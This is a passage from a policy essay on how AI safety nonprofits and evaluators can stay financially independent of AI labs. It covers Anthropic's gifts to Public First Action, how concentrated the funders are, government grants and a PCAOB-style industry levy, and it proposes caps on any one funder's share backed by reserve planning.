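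The biggest gap is that funders can decline to renew their gifts. Common Sense Media names the Institute's funders but doesn't give the size or length of their gifts, so outsiders can't tell whether the Institute could survive if the AI companies left. It lists the Bezos Family Foundation as a philanthropic funder, although the Bezos fortune comes from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* reports that the parent organization gets only half its funding from philanthropy. If its other income could cover the Institute for a year, the threat of losing a funder would be much weaker. Common Sense could resolve this by publishing the amounts and asking funders for several years' money at once.

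Common Sense campaigns for laws, but the Institute does not. This division resembles HEI's refusal to take policy positions, but it is less complete because the Institute is part of Common Sense. In January 2026 Common Sense and OpenAI merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI. Negotiating laws with OpenAI gives Common Sense a second relationship to protect with a company whose products its Institute rates.

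### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group that supports stronger AI rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). The group is affiliated with three super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Their main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

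The arrangement has almost nothing to keep Anthropic from influencing the group. Anthropic chose the recipient, and its February announcement listed the policies the group would support, including transparency rules for large AI developers, export controls on chips and targeted rules against biological weapons and cyberattacks, all of which Anthropic favors. Anthropic paid in two installments five months apart, so the group had a reason to please it after the first and may now hope for a third. Neither announcement mentions any right for Anthropic to approve the group's messages, but such a right would matter little when the two agree so closely.

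Anthropic's one restriction on the gift is that the group cannot use it to influence elections. Neither Anthropic nor the group told the public about this for two months. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. In the meantime, news outlets assumed that Anthropic was paying for campaign ads, which made the group look stronger than it was.

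The restriction separates Anthropic from elections less than it seems to. A 501(c)(4) group is usually thought to be safe if it spends less than half its money on elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic. The other $60 million would allow up to $30 million of election spending. Adding Anthropic's $40 million brings the total to $100 million and the limit to $50 million. Anthropic's gifts could therefore free the group to spend another $20 million on elections even if it fully obeyed the restriction. The group may choose to stay far below the limit, and donors can also give to the super PACs directly.

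Some Anthropic staff have done so. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported a personal gift from Dario Amodei, which the super PAC can use for or against candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two rival networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores.

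Critics of the gifts see a company using money to shape its own regulation, but their complaints differ. The researcher Molly White says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI's leaders and investors, who it says have together given more than $180 million to buy influence over AI policy.

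Anthropic answers that these policies don't benefit it, since good governance means more scrutiny of companies like itself. This is partly convincing. Transparency rules cost Anthropic less than they cost rivals that publish less, and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. But by July Anthropic was also calling for governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models, which could cost it a great deal. A better test would be whether Public First Action ever backs a bill that Anthropic opposes.

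The other complaint is about secrecy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculates that at least $5.5 million passed through Public First Action to its super PACs from donors it doesn't name. Leading the Future, by contrast, discloses its donors. Public First Action declined to discuss donors as a matter of policy, and its spokesman said the group is amplifying the public's call for safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation are trying to buy. That doesn't explain the anonymity, though it may justify raising the money. Since transparency is the group's first policy priority, it could ask its large donors for permission to name them.

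An advocacy group doesn't have to be as impartial as an evaluator, so these weaknesses matter less than they would at METR. But they matter a lot if legislators treat the group as speaking for AI safety as a whole. A lab that wanted to support advocacy without controlling it could give the money to an independent fund and let the fund divide it among several groups, including some that want stricter rules than the lab does.

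### What firewalls cost

Firewalls slow the work down. *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the US government's audit office, GAO, counted 49 HEI research projects under way and only four completed six years after HEI's launch. The Six Cities reanalysis came out three years after EPA set its limits. A lab may release several models in that time, so a body built like HEI can't decide whether a model is safe to release next month. It is better suited to checking disputed findings and funding research that takes years.

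Independent selection and review also cost money. In the year to June 2025, HEI spent $4.8 million on its own air pollution studies and another $1.5 million on planning, choosing and managing them and reviewing the results. That is 32 cents per dollar of research, excluding general administration. A $500,000 fund couldn't support two expert committees, so small funders would do better to share one intermediary.

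Excluding donors from decisions also means losing their knowledge. HEI still draws on its sponsors' knowledge by asking for their advice on its five-year plan, before anyone has proposed a study, and by using some of their experts as reviewers. Of the 21 people it thanked for reviewing work in its energy program in 2025, three worked for EPA, ExxonMobil or the American Petroleum Institute, all of which support HEI. Using sponsors' employees as reviewers weakens the separation between sponsors and review that Greenbaum described, although they are heavily outnumbered and HEI publishes their names.

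Donors may also give less when they lose control. The economists Catherine Eckel, David Herberich and Jonathan Meer tested a mild form of control on a public university's potential donors. They asked some for an unrestricted gift and let others direct some or all of their gift to the college they had graduated from. The option didn't make people more likely to give, but it made gifts larger, even though very few donors used it. The result may not carry over to billionaires, and a lab founder may care much more than these alumni about where the money goes. Still, it suggests that a small concession could help. A fund could let donors choose between broad areas, such as research on testing or on public policy, and leave the choice of grantees to people the donors can't replace.

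## Finding funders who do not depend on the labs

A firewall can stop a funder from steering an organization's work, but not from withdrawing its money. An organization that loses its largest funder can continue only if others replace that money, and few other AI safety funders are large enough to do so.

### One dominant funder

Todd helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund before writing *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024). He estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that its grantees often got about 80 percent of their budgets from it.

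Todd guessed that organizations Good Ventures wouldn't support could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to win a grant. These organizations included political campaigns, which foundations can't pay for, and perhaps 20 think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to appear influenced by an American funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than $19 million in that round, more than the $5 million to $15 million it had planned, but still left funding gaps.

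In June 2024 Good Ventures also announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, worth less than 5 percent of its annual giving, because it had stretched its leaders' attention too thin. It did not publish a list, but commenters on Berger's post *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) named the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally).

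In that discussion, Moskovitz said he thought the abandoned areas were valuable, but that some of them hurt the wider movement's reputation and he had limited energy for defending work he was less sure about. Nothing he wrote suggests that lab shares played any part. An organization that has dealt with every tie to a lab can still lose a funder because the donor is tired or embarrassed.

The research group Rethink Priorities lost support for much of its recent work. According to a contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures…*, the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, agreed to sustain the group's work on insects through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and, case by case, right-of-center AI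 policy. It had withdrawn from these areas more than a year earlier, and many nonprofits could not have waited that long.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, complained in the same discussion that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building grant programs meant to attract other funders. Moskovitz accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time and said he wanted more funders too. Another participant asked how a program that Open Philanthropy paid for could make the field less reliant on it, unless the money came as an endowment that nobody could take away. That condition is right, because a new funder isn't independent if the dominant funder still controls its money.

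In October 2025, a month before it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy publicly called for more AI safety funders. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that the organization had been slow to notice that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and welcomed a smaller fund's earlier support for some of that research. It also argued that policy groups need funders who suit their politics and location. A European think tank, for example, benefits from having visibly European funders.

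Coefficient said that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can let such a grantee accept another dollar from Good Ventures. For these reasons, Coefficient estimated that it could typically offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient is judging its own recommendations, but the reasoning is sound for any grantee that does limit its largest funder's share.

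Donors who take Coefficient's advice diversify a grantee's funding less than they seem to. Coefficient was already advising more than 20 donors on AI safety, and if its staff lost confidence in a grantee, several of those donors might stop funding it at once.

### More funders, and more lab money

A table of AI safety funders that circulated among donors and applicants in the summer of 2026 suggests that the field is becoming less concentrated:

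| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | OpenAI shares |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
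| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Four smaller funders | $19 million | $10 million | Various donors |
| Total | $554 million | $1.78 billion | |

Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' market shares. The result is 1 if there is only one supplier and close to 0 if there are many small ones. In 2025, Coefficient's 72 percent share contributed 0.52 and all the other funders together added only 0.02, for a total of 0.54. For 2026, Coefficient's share falls to 56 percent, which contributes 0.32. Longview adds 0.04, the OpenAI Foundation 0.02 and the rest very little, for a total of 0.38. Dividing 1 by these totals gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which rises from 1.8 to 2.6.

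The inputs are rough. The 2025 figure for Coefficient counts only its public grants, and the 2026 figure for Longview is double what it moved in half a year. Two of the smaller funders have no forecast for 2026. Some money is also counted twice, since Coefficient gives to one of the smaller funders and Moskovitz helped to start Lightcone Commons. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. If that giving stayed at $400 million, the 2026 total would be 0.26, and concentration would still fall.

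But the calculation treats each funder as a separate source, and many of them made money from the same companies. In the table, predicted giving from funders other than Coefficient rises by about $630 million from 2025 to 2026. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for 40 percent of this increase and Longview for nearly half. Anthropic's employees were expected to give to Longview, among others.

The people or organizations behind four of the funders in the table invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021: Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Macroscopic Ventures. Some may have sold their shares since. Schmidt made his fortune at Google, whose parent company owns Google DeepMind, and Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which also builds AI models.

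Exposure to the labs can grow even as funding becomes less concentrated, as a rough calculation shows. In September 2025, the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna had given away was worth about 6 percent of the money they could direct to charity. At the listing price, it was worth about 26 percent. If Coefficient's AI grants depend on the stake in that proportion, it backed about $25 million of them in 2025 and $260 million in 2026. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million makes the 2026 total $510 million. The share of the table's total that depends on Anthropic or OpenAI therefore rises from under 5 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, counting none of the money from Tallinn, Schmidt, Macroscopic or Longview's donors as dependent on either lab.

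Single organizations can have the same problem. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its principal supporters included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a research center at Georgetown University. The individuals behind the first three all invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Coefficient has also funded the Georgetown center. FAR.AI is much safer than an organization with one funder, because four sets of people would have to decide to stop funding it, but it may be no safer if Anthropic's shares collapse.

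Individual donors who respond to calls for more diverse funding may be selling lab shares to fund their donations. One reader told Todd that his post had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so they could donate quickly.

### Two Coefficients or one twice the size

Jack Lewars, whose firm Ultra Philanthropy advises large donors, argued in 2026 that the expected wave of AI money should create rivals to Coefficient. He would prefer two funders of Coefficient's present size to one twice as big.

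Lewars's main argument is that when nobody else could step in as majority funder, one program officer's uncertain judgment can decide whether a grantee survives. He says he has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. Critics of lab money worry about the same self-censorship, but in this case no lab is involved.

Lewars also thinks that people in separate organizations are more likely to catch each other's mistakes than the same people in one office, and that a scandal at a dominant funder would damage everyone it supports. A funder built to make $100 million grants will tend to handle $100,000 grants badly, because smaller grants need quick decisions and more tolerance for failure.

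Finally, Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Smith reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure, so its giving is already growing about as fast as Lewars thinks possible. If donors sent it much more, the extra money would sit unspent for a while.

Lewars disclosed that he stands to gain from this advice and asked readers to discount his argument accordingly. He sells advice to the donors who would have to choose among more funders, and he manages a small global health fund of the kind he wants them to support. His point about grantees still holds, since Coefficient itself says that many of them want other funders.

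The most practical objection is that experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder would probably hire them away from an old one. A manager at Coefficient wrote in the spring that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that hiring one fewer person usually meant that money went unspent for another year. Coefficient extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. According to Berger's letter, some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, so the labs are making the shortage worse. The OpenAI Foundation looks even more short-staffed. The table lists two full-time people there for $250 million of expected AI safety grants, or $125 million each, compared with about $14 million each at Coefficient.

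The shortage matters less for some grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people who know the field for a month or two and gives out millions of dollars on their advice. When one of them asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same, the manager answered that much of the new staff's time would go into finding gaps, designing organizations to fill them and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than answering applications. A second funder could leave that work to Coefficient and start by renewing support for established evaluators, whose track records are public. It would need only a few people, and it would protect the organizations that most need the freedom to upset others.

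Having several funders also duplicates work. Each has to investigate the same applicants and wants its own reports, and two of them may unknowingly pay for the same thing. Less experienced funders will make worse choices for a while. Lewars accepts these drawbacks for the sake of a healthier field later. They would matter more to someone who thinks the most dangerous AI systems will arrive in two or three years, because the benefits might come too late.

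The most serious objection is the unilateralist's curse, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues described. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether something happens. A harmful project, such as one that publishes methods that help someone build a weapon, can go ahead if just one funder misjudges it.

Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of backing a particular harmful project and a 60 percent chance of recognizing a particular good one, and that funders judge independently:

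| Rule | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| A single funder decides | 10% | 60% |
| Any one of five funders is enough | 41% | 99% |
| At least two of five must agree | 8% | 91% |

With five funders who each act alone, the harmful project is four times as likely to go ahead as with a single funder. If the five require a second opinion, they do better than the single funder on both counts. Lewars makes a similar point. He expects fewer than fifteen large funders and thinks that funders who consult each other are barely acting alone. A dominant funder has no equal who could talk it out of a mistake, and some critics consider Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI such a mistake.

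The table assumes that funders make unrelated mistakes. If they hire from the same small community and read the same forums, they will often make the same mistakes, and five funders will behave more like one. Adding funders would then increase both the danger and the benefit by less than the table shows.

Requiring two funders to agree would be a bad rule for work that criticizes labs. An evaluator with an unwelcome finding needs only one funder who doesn't mind, and if most funders own lab shares, a second approval could be hard to get. Funders should reserve the rule for projects that could cause irreversible harm, and let each other fund criticism without a second approval.

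Lewars's proposal has a bigger weakness for anyone who wants independence from labs. He says that only the labs' co-founders, the OpenAI Foundation and the trust that helps govern Anthropic could match Good Ventures' resources. A second Coefficient endowed by Anthropic's founders would keep grantees funded if the original closed, but it would do little for an organization that investigates Anthropic unless the founders gave up control and the new funder sold the shares.

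### Government money

The British government is the obvious place to look for larger sums. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and studies their risks. Most of this will fund AISI's own work, but the institute also makes grants. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, has £27 million.

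A nonprofit can't plan around government grants like AISI's. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, fewer than one in 13. Applicants also had to fit the government's idea of what was relevant and likely to lead to action. Officials will rarely want to pay for a campaign against their own policy, and government grants generally can't pay for lobbying.

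Public programs can also depend on the labs. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. A separate government laboratory, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to get £100 million from the Treasury and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The companies could cancel those credits. An applicant who wants to avoid lab money should ask which part of a public program would pay its grant and whether any company advises on who gets funded.

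AISI also depends on the labs in a way that grants don't change. It needs their permission to test models before release, so it has a relationship with them to protect. Unlike a private evaluator, though, AISI could get a legal right to that access from Parliament.

A government can also change its mind faster than a foundation. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. At the Health Effects Institute, the regulator cut its core support while the car companies kept paying. Government money suits multi-year research that a minister of either party would be happy to defend. It is a poor main source for an organization that may have to embarrass the government, for example by reporting that officials ignored a warning about a model.

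### General foundations and small donors

Foundations that give to many causes could pay for a lot of AI safety work. Coefficient estimated that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on limiting climate change in 2023, about 20 times as much as they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. A few percent of the climate figure would be comparable to what Coefficient's AI program gave in all of 2025.

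An applicant usually has to present its work as serving one of these foundations' own purposes, such as protecting workers, consumers or democracy. An organization that studies whether AI systems could escape human control may have trouble doing that honestly. General foundations also tend to decide slowly, and they change strategy when a new president arrives. Like most large portfolios, their endowments may contain shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, so a crash in AI shares would hurt them too, though far less than it would hurt a foundation that owned a lab. But a grant from a general foundation gives an organization credibility with people whom a grant from an AI safety funder would not persuade. METR gains more credibility from the Pew Charitable Trusts' support than the size of the grant would suggest.

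Small donors impose the fewest conditions. An organization need not fear losing any one of them, and they can give to political campaigns and lobbying groups that foundations can hardly fund. But the sums are small. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants from donations, gave about $3 million in 2025. Manifund, a website where donors back projects directly, made 234 grants that year totaling about $6 million, or about $26,000 each. To replace a $5 million foundation grant, an organization would need 50,000 people to give $100 a year, and it would have to spend part of the money finding them.

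An organization that relies on small donations also depends on public attention. Donations may surge after an AI accident and dry up a year later, and appeals that alarm people raise more money than careful ones. An evaluator funded this way would face pressure to sound frightening instead of pressure to go easy on labs, and that would hurt its credibility just as much. Individual donors would do better to follow Todd's suggestion, finding promising organizations too small for Coefficient to notice and supporting them until a larger funder takes over. Small donors can do much more for advocacy groups, whose supporters are a political asset as well as a source of money.

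### A compulsory levy

All of these funders can stop giving. A government can prevent that by legally requiring an industry to pay, as the United States does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the energy company Enron and others collapsed following accounting frauds. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them for bad work.

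The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) charges an annual fee to listed companies and securities brokers, not to the audit firms it inspects. Each year it submits a budget to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, and the fee cannot exceed the expenses the board is allowed to recover (SEC, *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget*, 2026). The 2026 fee came to $306 million, of which listed companies paid $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*).

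Audit firms don't fund the PCAOB, so they can't punish it by withholding money, and the listed companies that do fund it can't withhold their fees. The PCAOB's budget determines the total it collects, so a stock market crash would change how much each payer owes without reducing the total. A lab's founder, by contrast, can withhold gifts, and a crash could reduce them.

A similar levy on AI companies could fund a public body that chose evaluators, set their terms and paid them. If six large companies split a $306 million levy equally, each would owe $51 million, less than 0.1% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its listing. The levy would raise more than twice what METR would raise in a year at its recent pace.

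In accounting, the PCAOB spreads its fee over thousands of companies, so few of them have much reason to fight it. An AI levy would instead fall on a handful of companies that already spend heavily on politics. Those companies would also be the ones examined, so the public body would have to keep them out of every decision about evaluators.

A levy doesn't protect a body from legislators who want to end its funding, as the PCAOB's recent history shows. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have ended the board's funding and given its work to the SEC. The official who interprets the Senate's rules blocked the provision because it didn't qualify for a process that needs only a simple majority, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*.

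In July 2025, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign. According to *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, by the law firm Parker Poe, the SEC later removed four of the five board members and named a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner-level executive of EY, one of the largest audit firms. The SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' pay by 42 percent. Parker Poe told its clients to expect gentler inspections and fewer penalties. Audit firms had complained that Williams's proposals would burden them and change their role.

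Atkins defends this control on the grounds that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" (quoted in King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*), so the SEC has to watch how the board spends it. He is right that someone has to, since a body that could set its own tax without oversight would be hard to defend. But the official who approves the budget can use that power to weaken the inspector, and an industry that can't withhold the fee can lobby that official instead.

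The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, down 9.4 percent, and the fee fell by 18.4 percent. In November 2026 the board approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about an eighth less than in 2025. The board is still much bigger than any AI evaluator, and its income has been steadier than the Health Effects Institute's, but it has lost some of its freedom to be strict.

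An AI levy would also need protection from political and industry influence. Congress could set a minimum budget for several years, allow the government to remove board members only for misconduct, and bar people who recently worked for a lab from leading the board. A nonprofit can campaign for such a law, but it can't count on the money for next year's budget.

### Setting a cap and planning for an exit

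An organization can start with a limit on how much of its budget may come from any one source. The right limit depends on its reserves, which have to cover the largest source's share until a replacement arrives:

*reserves needed, in months of spending = largest source's share × months needed to replace it*

With a replacement time of 12 months and a budget of $10 million, the formula gives:

| Largest source's share | Reserves needed | Cost |
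|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.6 months | $8 million |
| 50% | 6 months | $5 million |
| 30% | 3.6 months | $3 million |

The typical grantee Todd describes gets 80 percent of its funding from one funder and has six months of reserves, so it would run out of money seven and a half months after losing that funder.

Replacing a main funder could take more than twelve months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November. An organization that lost its main funder in August would have missed those rounds and, if the next year's dates were similar, would wait more than a year for an answer. Lightcone Commons would shorten the wait, since it plans four rounds a year with about two months between application and decision, but its expected total for 2026 is only $20 million.

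A 50 percent cap on one funder's share has the side effect of doubling other donors' power over a nonprofit's budget. Suppose a nonprofit with this cap gets $5 million from Coefficient and $5 million from others. If one of the others gives $1 million more, the nonprofit can accept another $1 million from Coefficient. But if a donor of $1 million leaves, the nonprofit must also turn down $1 million from Coefficient, and its budget falls to $8 million. The board can avoid this by measuring the cap as an average over three years and putting anything above the limit into reserves. Money already in the bank gives the funder no hold over the organization, so there is little point in refusing it.

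The cap should apply to the original source of the money or to the person who decides where it goes, whichever is more concentrated. Three foundations funded by the same lab count as one source, and five donors who follow the same adviser count as one decision-maker. A board that has taken an inventory of its funders will have most of this information, and it can ask other funders for it when they offer a grant.

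Reaching the cap usually means raising more money elsewhere. An organization that gets $8 million of its $10 million budget from one funder could reach 50 percent by replacing $3 million of that with money from other funders, or by raising an additional $6 million from them. Either will take a good part of a director's time and probably a full-time fundraiser, and each new funder will want its own reports. It makes sense to ask the main funder for help. Coefficient has occasionally matched other donors' gifts dollar for dollar to encourage grantees to diversify, and a funder that says it wants its grantees to have other donors should be willing to pay for a fundraiser and some reserves.

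The board should also write a plan for losing its largest funder while relations are still good. It can ask the funder to promise a year's notice and a final grant, and to say now which of the organization's projects it feels least sure about. When Good Ventures dropped a handful of areas in 2024, other funders funded only some of the work, so the plan should name, for each project, two possible replacements, their application dates, and the point at which the board would close the project if neither agreed to fund it.

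Money with no connection to a lab will be scarce for years, so organizations should reserve it for the work most likely to anger a lab. For example, a nonprofit might pay for its investigations of Anthropic from its reserves and a general foundation's grant, and use a lab employee's gift for a training course. This protects the investigations only if they could continue after the course closed. If both rely on the same managers, offices and computers, losing the gift would still put the investigations at risk, so the board should budget for those shared costs from the independent money first.
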